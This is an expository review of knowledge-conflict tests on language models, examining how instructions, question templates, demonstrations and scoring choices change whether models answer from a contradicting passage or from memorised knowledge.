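# How instructions and prompt wording change the results of knowledge-conflict tests on language models

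## Knowledge-conflict tests and the parts of their prompts

In a knowledge-conflict test, an experimenter gives a language model a passage that contradicts a fact it learned in training, asks a question about that fact, and records whether the answer matches the passage or the learned fact. Researchers use these tests to study how much a model relies on documents and how much on memory. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. The results depend heavily on the parts of the prompt other than the passage: the instruction, the form of the question, any solved examples, the chat format and any earlier turns of the conversation.

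A language model picks up facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, while learning to predict text from a very large collection of documents. These facts are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can then produce them on request. They are called parametric knowledge, or memorised knowledge. This knowledge goes out of date, includes errors from the training text, and is expensive to correct by further training.

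Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. A search step fetches documents related to the question, and software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This helps only if the model uses the documents, and it does harm if they are wrong. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that researchers have barely explored when a model should rely on fetched text over memorised knowledge. Which source the model should use can also change within one conversation. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, describe a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. The model should keep to the article when the user asks for its main argument, but draw on what it learned elsewhere when the user then asks for criticisms of that argument.

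If the document in the prompt agrees with the model's memory, the output doesn't show which of them the answer came from, so researchers make them disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model would answer without it. Experimenters mostly have to create these cases because, as Augenstein reports, they are rare in the text that a search step returns.

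### One test from start to finish

The experimenter first asks the model a question with no passage, such as "What is the capital of Poland?" The reply, presumably Warsaw, counts as the memorised answer whether or not it is true. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, define it as the model's response to the question in isolation. They apply the same idea to programming, where the "passage" is a notice that a function the model tends to use is now obsolete. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that their models had answered correctly before the change, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, also kept wrong answers, reasoning that those are stored in the weights too.

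Skipping this first step is risky because a model that doesn't know a fact can appear to be choosing the prompt over its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran conflict tests on 31 models and found that small ones almost never gave a book's author from memory when the prompt named a different author. When asked for the authors with no conflicting statement present, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of them, so there was no memory for the prompt to override.

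Studies deal in several ways with facts the model may not reliably know. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, test models that take both text and images, and discard every item whose fact the model cannot recall. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, keep all items but report separately on those the model answers correctly without a passage. They rely on a single reply per question, which they acknowledge is a limitation. In a stricter check, Xie and colleagues had each model write a text supporting its own answer, gave that text back as the only evidence, and dropped the item if the answer changed. On questions from PopQA, a collection about people, places and works, the answer changed for between 2.3% of items (Llama2-70B) and 16.6% (Vicuna-33B), so some of the remembered answers were evidently not very firm.

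Next the experimenter picks a false answer of the same type, here another city, London, and writes a passage that supports it. This false answer is the passage answer. The experimenter then gives the model the passage and the question together and classifies the output as memorised, passage or neither.

Outputs can be hard to sort. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match with either the memorised answer or the passage answer. They read 40 outputs that had matched neither after an ordinary name swap, and found that a fifth were variants of one or the other, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", while nearly half were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by offering a multiple-choice list of the memorised answer, the passage answer and "Uncertain", which makes scoring easy but also changes the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues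 looked for either answer in the first ten tokens (word pieces) of output. As a check, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers, a method that cannot detect a third answer. Lai and Huang used another language model to sort the outputs, and they split "neither" into abstentions and other errors.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

The older way to make a false passage is to take a true one and have software replace every mention of the answer with another person, place, organisation, date or number. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a passage in which the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917, altered so that it declares war on Taiwan. This method takes little effort and works on thousands of questions, but the text around the replaced answer still fits the original. When Longpre and colleagues graded a sample by hand, they found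 84% of the ordinary swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the untouched passages. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a swap makes London the capital of the USA, but the same sentence still mentions the Washington Monument.

They instead had ChatGPT write the passage from scratch, giving it the false claim and asking for realistic supporting evidence, made up if necessary. One passage presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a listing on a government website. A second model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, then checked that each passage supported its answer. Models adopted the false answer far more often with these passages than with swapped names, which is one source of the long-running disagreement between the two papers about how strongly models resist conflicting evidence.

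Lai and Huang also mostly use fluent false passages, written in the style of news reports, but for each question they add a true passage and one that lacks the answer as controls. All three passages are matched in length. The true passage is important because a prompt that made a model ignore every document would score very well on a test with only false passages.

### Two ways to count

The passage-following rate is the share of all conflict items on which the model gives the passage answer. The other common measure is the memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues define as

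MR = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the rate of original (memorised) answers and p_s the rate of substituted (passage) answers. An MR of 0 means that the model never gave the memorised answer when it gave one of the two, and an MR of 1 means that it always did. Outputs in the "neither" class count in the passage-following rate, as part of the total, and drop out of MR altogether.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 conflict items under three prompts. The numbers are invented.

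| Prompt | Passage answers | Memorised answers | Neither | Passage-following rate | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 10/40 = 0.25 |

A and C have the same MR, although the model followed the passage twice as often under A. A and B are harder to compare. From A to B, the passage-following rate falls, which suggests less reliance on the passage, but MR also falls, which suggests less reliance on memory. Both are correct, because under B the model gave many more answers that came from neither source or that the scoring failed to recognise.

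Something like this seems to have happened in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). The prompt in one experiment instructed five models to use their own knowledge and disregard a false document. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document 11.8% of the time according to the headline figure, but the breakdown by how well known each fact is adds up to 6 items out of 100. The two figures agree if 49 answers matched neither source and the headline calculation left them out, since 6 of the remaining 51 is 11.8%. Some of those 49 may be scoring failures, because the string matching ignored words under six letters and could miss short surnames.

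MR also cannot distinguish a model that prefers the passage from one that never had the original answer, as Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. The obvious precaution is to report the underlying rates next to the ratio, as Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) do in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*.

### One item, several prompts

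The Polish example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, for a total of 62,992 prompts. The passage is a single sentence, shown here in its original form and then in three variants written for illustration.

| Form | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Completion prompt, no instruction | The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
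| With a passage-only instruction | Answer from the passage and ignore anything else you know. Passage: The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
| With an own-knowledge instruction | Answer from what you know and ignore the passage. Passage: The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
| With a demonstration | The capital of Kenya is Lima. Q: What is the capital of Kenya? A: Lima. The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |

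A completion prompt is plain text that the model continues. The one in the first row doesn't indicate which city the experimenter wants, and Yu and colleagues call the task ambiguous. Their models produced one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, so the outputs are easy to sort, but neither city is a mistake. The right answer is London in the second row and Warsaw in the third. The demonstration is a solved example placed before the test question. Its answer copies a false capital from its own passage, so it points to London without any instruction.

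The fifth form is a chat, where the same words are placed in a chat template, a set of special markers that divide the prompt into messages from the system, the user and the assistant. The system prompt, which the developer usually writes, comes first and might include an instruction to rely on supplied documents. The user's message then contains the sentence about London and the question, and the model writes the assistant's reply. The prompt may also include an earlier turn, such as one in which the assistant answered "Warsaw".

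Researchers face a trade-off over whether to use a chat template when they compare base models, which have only been through the first stage of training on text, with post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions, chat or reason. Fouilhé and colleagues left the template out for all 31 of their models, because giving it only to the post-trained ones would have mixed the effect of the training with the effect of the format. But this meant testing chat models in a format most of their users never see.

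The question template is the fixed wording into which each item is inserted. Even for a plain question, an experimenter can vary the template, for example by dropping the "Q:" and "A:" and ending on the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, turn the passage into a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. The parts of the prompt to examine are the instruction, the question template, the demonstrations, the chat format with its system prompt, and the earlier turns.

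### The model or the choice of prompt

Longpre and colleagues could largely avoid these choices. They gave their models a question and a passage with no instruction, because the models had already learned the task from training on such pairs. A general-purpose model has no single task, so the experimenter has to set one, and even omitting the instruction is a choice. Xie and colleagues tried ten instructions in preliminary experiments and adopted the most stable. This was sensible, but it doesn't tell us what results the other nine would have produced.

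Changing the instruction can change the result greatly. Lai and Huang gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same questions and the same false passages under two instructions, for events that predate the end of its training data. When told to use both sources and, where they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct, o4-mini adopted the false answer on 33.9% of items. When told to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain, it adopted the false answer on 87.0%. The model would seem fairly resistant to false documents from the first test alone, but gullible from the second. Since an experimenter must choose some prompt, it is unclear whether such a result describes the model or the choice of prompt.

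A model may fail a test because it cannot use a source or because the prompt did not ask it to. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a false sentence on 97.6% of 450 items when the prompt contained only the sentence and a question. When instructed to use its own knowledge on a 100-item subset, it followed the sentence on only the 6 items mentioned above, so it could resist on most items but did not do so by default. The small models had no memory of any book's author, so no instruction could have made them answer from memory.

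Minder and colleagues divide the task into three parts: retrieving an answer from memory, retrieving another from the passage, and choosing which to give. Their test runs each item twice, once with an instruction to use only the passage and once with an instruction to ignore it, and counts the item as correct only if the model gives the right answer both times. A model that always copies the passage or always answers from memory therefore scores zero. Success on both runs shows that the model can use either source when asked. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack one of the answers or may have both and not follow the instruction.

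## The phrase "based on the given text", opinion questions and demonstrations

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced the narrator's-opinion template, was the first systematic comparison of prompts in conflict tests. It tested five templates, each with three choices of demonstrations. The main models were text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003, and small open models are now far better than Llama-2-7B-chat. Other researchers adopted the templates and were still testing them in 2025.

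Zhou and colleagues used two tasks. For reading comprehension, they took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, and swapped the answers as Longpre and colleagues had done. In relation extraction, the model reads a text that mentions two people, places or organisations and picks the relationship between them from a list. To create a conflict, they inserted the original pair of names into a text that expressed a different relationship. They kept an item only if the model gave the original answer with no passage present, so the model had recalled that answer at least once for every item. This left 2,773 reading-comprehension questions for text-davinci-003.

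### Five templates

The table applies the five templates to the Polish example.

| Template | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Base | The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
| Attributed | The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland based on the given text? A: |
| Instruction | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
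| Opinion | Bob said, "The capital of Poland is London." Q: What is the capital of Poland in Bob's opinion? A: |
| Opinion plus instruction | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. Bob said, "The capital of Poland is London." Q: What is the capital of Poland in Bob's opinion? A: |

In relation extraction, the list of options comes just before the "A:". None of the five is a full passage-only instruction, because none directs the model to ignore prior knowledge.

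The idea behind Bob comes from how people answer questions. People can often answer a factual question from memory because it usually has one correct answer, but to report someone else's opinion they have to read what that person said, because opinions differ. Zhou and colleagues expected language models to draw more on the passage for opinion questions too, since a memorised answer may not be enough.

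Another, simpler explanation is that the Bob question has a different correct answer. Under the base template, either city is a defensible answer. But if the question asks for Bob's opinion and Bob said that the capital is London, "Warsaw" is wrong. A model can answer "London" without treating the claim as true. If this is right, the opinion template removes most of the conflict, so a high score shows that the model can report what a text claims but is little evidence of which source it treats as more reliable. The phrase "based on the given text" has a similar effect. Both explanations predict more passage answers, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

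Zhou and colleagues used automatic prompt engineering to produce the instruction for the instruction template. This method gives a language model a few solved items, has it propose instructions that might have produced those answers, and keeps the candidate that scores best on a separate set of items. In the conflict tests, the solved items contained false passages, so the search favoured instructions that led the model to follow false passages. The table shows the instruction selected for reading comprehension. For relation extraction, the search selected "identify the relationship between two entities from a list of options", which doesn't mention the text.

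### The effect of the wording

These are the memorisation ratios of text-davinci-003 on reading comprehension, for every combination of template and demonstrations.

| Template | No demonstrations | Factual demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
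| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Without demonstrations, adding "based on the given text" cut the ratio by more than half, and asking for Bob's opinion cut it by more than two thirds. In one item, an altered passage has Bosco headlining the Super Bowl halftime show in 2017. The model answered "Lady Gaga" under the base, attributed and instruction templates, and "Bosco" under both templates that asked for Bob's opinion. The altered passage still mentions *Joanne*, a Lady Gaga album, so the memorised answer had some support in the text.

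The drop from 11.0% to 9.1% overstates the gain from adding the instruction to the opinion template. Memorised answers fell from 9.8% to 7.9% of items, but the passage-following rate did not rise. It was 79.4% without the instruction and 79.1% with it.

Llama-2-7B-chat gave similar results without demonstrations. Its ratio was 44.6% with the base template, 26.4% with the attributed phrase, 20.2% with the instruction, 16.4% with the opinion question and 15.1% with the last two combined.

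On relation extraction the wording had less effect, and the attributed phrase slightly raised the ratio, from 22.5% to 24.6% on text-davinci-003 and from 81.6% to 83.5% on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues write that every template beat the base one, which is not true here. A rise of two points could be chance, although it occurred on both models. Perhaps a question about how two names are related, followed by a list of options, already reads as a question about the text, so the phrase adds little. The instruction that never mentions the text lowered the ratio of text-davinci-003 to 17.1%, so the literal meaning of an added phrase is evidently a poor predictor of its effect.

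### Demonstrations as an unstated instruction

The demonstrations made a larger difference than the templates. For each test question, Zhou and colleagues searched a training set for the most similar items and placed up to 16 of them, with their answers, before the question. Factual demonstrations had the original passage and answer. In counterfactual demonstrations, a name in the passage was replaced, and the new name was the answer.

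In the earlier demonstration about Kenya, a model could only arrive at "Lima" by copying the passage. If the passage and the answer both gave Nairobi, the example would fit either copying the passage or remembering the fact. Sixteen examples like the "Lima" one amount to an instruction to copy from the passage, although the prompt never states one.

The same point can be put as a calculation. Let C be the rule "copy from the passage" and R the rule "recall from memory". After one demonstration with answer a, the odds between the rules are

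odds(C : R) after = odds(C : R) before × P(a | C) / P(a | R)

For "Nairobi", both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds barely change. For "Lima", P(a | R) is close to 0, so the odds shift strongly towards copying. This calculation describes how much evidence each example contains, though a language model need not carry it out.

The counterfactual column of the table is consistent with this. With these demonstrations, the ratio fell to 7.0% even under the base template, and the gap between the best and worst templates shrank from 26 points to 4, so the wording mattered little once the examples had shown the model which rule to use. On relation extraction, Llama-2's ratio under the base template fell by even more, from 81.6% to 16.2%.

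The results for factual demonstrations are more puzzling. They raised the ratio under all five templates, from 35.2% to 53.3% with the base one, though they should have no effect if they contain no evidence either way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model is biased towards the simpler method, because questions built on Wikipedia mostly ask for general knowledge and the examples can be answered without reading the text. The relation extraction results give this some support. The relationship in a particular text is harder to guess from memory, and on that task factual demonstrations lowered the base ratio slightly, from 22.5% to 20.6%. Another possible explanation is that a run of general-knowledge questions with short correct answers makes the prompt resemble a quiz. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

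With Llama-2, by contrast, factual demonstrations hardly changed the base ratio on reading comprehension (44.6% to 41.1%) but undid much of the benefit of the better templates. The ratio for opinion plus instruction rose from 15.1% to 27.5%.

Zhou and colleagues recorded whether each output contained the passage answer and whether it consisted of that answer alone (an exact match). Under the base template, factual demonstrations raised text-davinci-003's exact-match score from 6.2% to 35.1%, but the share of outputs containing the passage answer fell from 59.0% to 43.3%. The demonstrations had made the model answer more briefly and follow the passage less often. A reader who saw only the exact-match scores would have wrongly concluded that factual demonstrations greatly improved the model's use of the passage.

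### Measuring a tendency or teaching a task

It is doubtful whether a result with counterfactual demonstrations describes how a model behaves by default. Zhou and colleagues made the demonstrations with the same swapping procedure as the test items, so the model had seen up to 16 examples of the swap before the test question. The 3.0% does establish that, with those demonstrations and the combined template, text-davinci-003 can find the swapped name and repeat it almost every time. It gave the passage answer on 90.9% of items.

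Most of the memorised answers under the base template therefore came from how the model interpreted an unclear request, not from an inability to read the passage. But this doesn't make 35.2% the model's true tendency, since adding factual demonstrations gave 53.3%.

Counterfactual demonstrations also make models harder to compare, because a model may score better with them simply by learning quickly from examples, regardless of how much it otherwise relies on documents. Demonstrations can also teach a model to answer from memory instead of from the document, and researchers who study models' internals use both kinds.

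### Correct passages and passages without an answer

A prompt that makes a model copy more from the passage could make its answers less accurate when there is no conflict. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the same reading-comprehension questions with the original passages. Without demonstrations, the outputs of text-davinci-003 contained the right answer on 92.1% of items under the base template and 90.5% under opinion plus instruction. With counterfactual demonstrations, the figures were 93.6% and 92.7%. These results are reassuring, but the test was not demanding, because the passage and the model's memory agreed on every item and the model could answer correctly from either.

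Their abstention test had 113 multiple-choice questions about news, each with documents from a web search. For 50 of them, the documents didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was "I don't know". Without demonstrations, text-davinci-003 made that choice on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions under the base template, 65.3% with the attributed phrase, 83.3% with the opinion question and 87.8% with opinion plus instruction. It got every answerable question right with every prompt. So the wording that makes a model more likely to follow a false passage also makes it less likely to guess when the passage doesn't contain the answer, which is useful in a system that has to keep to its documents.

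For this test, the automatic search chose the instruction "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs". It raised correct abstentions to 81.6% even when the prompt contained no such pairs. As in relation extraction, the instruction's literal content doesn't explain why it worked.

Demonstrations can make a model abstain even when it should answer. Under the base template, three solved examples raised Llama-2's correct abstentions from 14.3% to 69.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 56.5%.

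### The same wording on newer models

The templates became standard baselines. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) calls the attributed prompt "a standard RAG approach" and uses it as a baseline, and *FaithfulRAG* (2025) does the same with the opinion prompt. Such papers aim to outperform the older prompts with other methods, but their baseline results also show how the old wording works on newer models.

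In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the attributed prompt and the combined opinion-and-instruction prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two kinds of conflict. The artificial conflicts come from ConFiQA and use false passages. In the natural conflicts, the passage is accurate and the model's memory is wrong. To find these, they asked the model each question several times with no passage, kept questions on which it gave the same answer at least half the time, and selected those where two other language models agreed that this answer contradicted the passage. The table gives some of the results for the plain, attributed and combined prompts, in that order.

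| Test set | Kind of conflict | Passage answers (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, single-step questions | Artificial | 26.2 / 47.3 / 66.2 | 59.5 / 35.3 / 17.1 |
| ConFiQA, several false facts | Artificial | 4.5 / 6.6 / 11.6 | 75.1 / 69.0 / 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | Natural | 53.1 / 55.4 / 49.3 | 21.4 / 16.7 / 14.3 |
| HotpotQA | Natural | 60.3 / 58.9 / 47.8 | 18.7 / 19.1 / 18.3 |
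| SearchQA | Natural | 66.8 / 62.5 / 52.3 | 13.6 / 14.4 / 15.0 |

The first row closely matches the 2023 finding. On simple questions with an invented answer, both prompts help a lot, and the one with Bob helps more. On natural conflicts, however, the combined prompt produced fewer passage answers than the plain prompt on all six collections that Huang and colleagues tested, and the attributed phrase did so on five of them. The memorisation ratio mostly hides this drop because memorised answers fell too. On Natural Questions, the ratio improved from 21.4% to 14.3% even though the model gave the correct passage answer less often. This may be because a page of search results doesn't read like something Bob would say, but Huang and colleagues don't investigate it. The prompts also had less room to help, since the model already preferred the passage under the plain prompt.

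*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tests the combined prompt on three more models, scored by exact match. On single-step ConFiQA questions, the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.0% to 67.4%, Mistral-7B-v0.3 from 44.0% to 65.5%, and Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, from 64.2% to only 69.2%. On a version of the reading-comprehension set SQuAD with conflicting facts, no model's score moved by more than two points. On FaithEval, where the conflict arises from a chain of reasoning, Llama fell from 53.1% to 15.1%, Mistral from 37.7% to 14.1%, and Qwen3 from 23.8% to 13.9%. The prompt therefore can't be assumed harmless, although part of the drop could come from phrasing, since exact match is strict and the Bob template may well change how a model words its answers.

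Larger models also respond strongly to prompt changes, at least when the starting prompt has no instructions about the passage or solved examples. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote or generated about a dozen prompts for each test set and used a small validation set to choose the best one for each of 11 models. They scored the first token of the answer. One test set, CounterFact, consists of one-sentence false facts, and its default prompt had neither an instruction about the passage nor solved examples. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the false sentence on 25.7% of items and GPT-4.1 mini on 2.6%. With the chosen prompts, these rates rose to 95.6% and 100%. Because the chosen prompts could combine instructions with solved examples, the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

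The default prompt for altered Natural Questions passages already included an instruction and two factual demonstrations. Searching for a better prompt achieved little there, and GPT-4.1 fell from 54.2% to 49.2%. Hagström and colleagues conclude that the large gains on CounterFact come partly from a poor default prompt, and they ask whether some technical methods for making models use documents only make up for poor prompting. This is a fair question about any paper that compares a new method with a prompt containing only a passage and a question.

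The improved prompts also made some models less likely to keep their memorised answer when the sentence in the prompt was irrelevant. On CounterFact, GPT-4.1 mini kept its memorised answer on 92.4% of items under the default prompt and 78.3% under the improved one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 84.5% to 35.3%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, from 96.0% to 94.0%, so a more capable model may be better at telling relevant sentences from irrelevant ones when given such prompts.

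Models released since 2023 are therefore still sensitive to wording, and the attributed and opinion prompts still help on short, artificial conflicts. However, the ranking of the templates changes with other kinds of passage. There is less evidence on demonstrations. None of these newer comparisons changes the demonstrations alone, so it is unclear whether factual examples still push a model towards its memory. The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B, date from spring 2025.

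The base template is still in use. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026) uses a general conflict prompt that consists of a false passage, the question and the word "Answer:", with no shared system prompt and no instruction. This is close to the template under which text-davinci-003 gave its highest ratio without demonstrations, and to the kind of default prompt whose results a better prompt overturned almost completely on GPT-4.1 mini.

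## Instructions to use only the passage or only the model's own knowledge

The attributed phrase and the question about Bob's opinion only hint at the source the experimenter wants the model to use. Naming the source is more direct and leaves only one correct answer. A model that can use both sources and follow instructions should then do well whether it is told to use only the passage or only its own knowledge. Two studies that include recent models disagree about how close those models come to doing so.

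### The same false sentence under two instructions

Jeripity Venkata took 100 questions from PopQA, split evenly among subjects of low, medium and high popularity, and paired each with a false one-sentence passage, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Five models answered every question twice, once with each of two prompts. The passage-only prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and ruled out prior knowledge. The own-knowledge prompt included a warning that the document "may contain errors" and the instruction "Use your own knowledge, not the document."

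The published passage-following rate was 100% for all five models under the passage-only instruction and ranged from 6.1% to 70.8% under the own-knowledge instruction. These rates appear to leave out answers that matched neither source, as the Gemini figures discussed earlier suggested. The last three columns of this table give the missing counts for the own-knowledge instruction, inferred from a separate breakdown by popularity.

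| Model | Published passage-following rate | Passage answers (of 100) | Memorised answers (of 100) | Neither (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini almost stopped repeating the false sentence, but it is less clear whether they returned to their memorised answers. Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but on the inferred counts it did so on 61 of 100 items. Some of the remaining answers may be scoring failures, and others may be new guesses, because the study did not limit the items to facts the models knew. Without a passage, accuracy on the full set of 450 questions ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5.

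The models followed the sentence 100% of the time under the passage-only instruction, but most of them did so almost every time without it. With no instruction, the rate on the full set was between 97.6% and 99.1% for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, about 96% for DeepSeek and about 85% for Llama. Nearly all of the difference between the two prompts therefore comes from the own-knowledge instruction.

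Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, ahead of the popularity of the fact and whether the model had already given its own answer. This is right for the conditions tested, but those were narrow, with single-sentence passages that gave no reasons or evidence. With 100 items, counts of 5 and 6 answers matching the passage are too close to rank GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. The own-knowledge prompt also combines two changes, because it tells the model to use its own knowledge and warns that the passage may be wrong. Testing the instruction and the warning separately would have shown how much each contributes.

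### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) report much worse results in *Task Matters*. They drew their questions from two collections in which each question has at least two defensible answers, each with its own supporting passage. To find which answer a model had memorised, they asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The number of questions left ranged from 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

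The researchers then paired each question with different passages. One agreed with the model's answer. Another, the plausible contradiction, was the existing passage supporting the answer that the model had rejected. For the implausible contradiction, GPT-4o rewrote the passage to conflict with common knowledge or basic logic. For example, if a model answers that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to an alien dance party is implausible.

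The same passages appeared in several tasks, four of which matter here.

| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence in the passage |
| Passage-only | Answer strictly from the passage | The passage answer |
| Own-knowledge | Ignore everything supplied and answer from belief | The memorised answer |
| Combined | Use both the passage and prior knowledge | Both answers |

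Except in extraction, the model chose from four options after writing an explanation.

GPT-5.2 had trouble with both instructions, but on different kinds of passage. Under the passage-only instruction, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with the model. Under the own-knowledge instruction, when it was supposed to ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one.

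The detailed results cover only the five open models. Each cell lists accuracy with an agreeing passage, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one, in that order.

| Model | Passage-only (%) | Own-knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 28.5 / 38.2 | 62.6 / 18.4 / 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 11.9 / 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 / 16.0 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 31.6 / 50.4 |
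| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 / 47.2 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 48.5 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 / 70.2 / 41.6 | 76.7 / 25.7 / 48.4 |

In the own-knowledge column, every model did worse with a plausible contradiction than with an implausible one. The passage-only column is less consistent, since two of the five models did better with the implausible passage. Qwen2.5-14B lost 46 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36, both more than the 31-point loss for GPT-5.2 that Sun and colleagues describe as the largest of its kind.

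The models could evidently find the answer in the passage. In the extraction task, contradictions lowered scores little or not at all, and Mistral-7B's score for overlap with the correct sentence was higher with implausible passages (85.2) than with agreeing ones (76.7). But some of the passage-only scores are low even where the passage and the model's memory agree, so choosing the wrong source cannot explain them. OLMo2-13B scored 25.9% there, about what random guessing among four options would give. For the weaker models, this test probably measures largely trouble with the format.

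Sun and colleagues also extended the plausible passage with reasons supporting the false answer. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised passage-only accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% and cut own-knowledge accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1%. Own-knowledge accuracy fell in all five open models. Repeating the original passage to the same length also raised passage-only accuracy, but it lowered own-knowledge accuracy less. The content of a passage thus still affects the answer when a model is told to ignore it.

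The combined task is harder to interpret. The prompt says that the source is not always reliable, and the model must select both answers to pass. With a plausible contradiction, none of the open models did so on more than 2.1% of items. However, the prompt tells the model to select several options only if it considers more than one correct. A model that weighed the two sources and reasonably settled on one would therefore fail.

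An instruction to disregard prior knowledge can also fail when a model grades answers. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference answer and told it to assume the reference was correct and not to check facts. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and the human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans (1 is perfect agreement). Many conflict tests now use a language model to sort answers, so this kind of failure could affect their results.

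### Why the two studies disagree

Jeripity Venkata reports that a passage-only instruction works every time and that an own-knowledge instruction works well on the best models, but Sun and colleagues report that even GPT-5.2 often fails under both. The studies tested different models on different items, so the following explanations are inferences from the two designs.

Under the passage-only instruction, the length and form of the passage probably matter most. "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" answers "Who directed Supercock?" in almost the same words, so the model only has to copy a name. This is close to the extraction task in *Task Matters*, where contradictions also did little harm. The longer passages in the passage-only task can require some interpretation, which makes it easier for prior knowledge to interfere.

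The answer format may add to this. A multiple-choice list shows the memorised answer next to the passage answer, which makes an absurd passage answer look like an option to eliminate. A free-answer prompt doesn't show the memorised answer. Absurdity alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random from the right category, and the full set included an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

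Under the own-knowledge instruction, the choice of questions is a more likely cause. PopQA asks for facts such as the director of a film, and the false sentence offers no support for its claim. *Task Matters* uses questions on which real sources disagree, and its plausible contradiction is one of those sources. A model told to answer from its own belief may already have been persuaded by that source. Scoring its answer as a failure to follow the instruction assumes that reading the passage should not change the model's belief. The recovery from 33.7% to 71.8% with implausible passages fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that finds plausible text harder to ignore. The prompts differ too, since only Jeripity Venkata's own-knowledge prompt warned of errors in the document.

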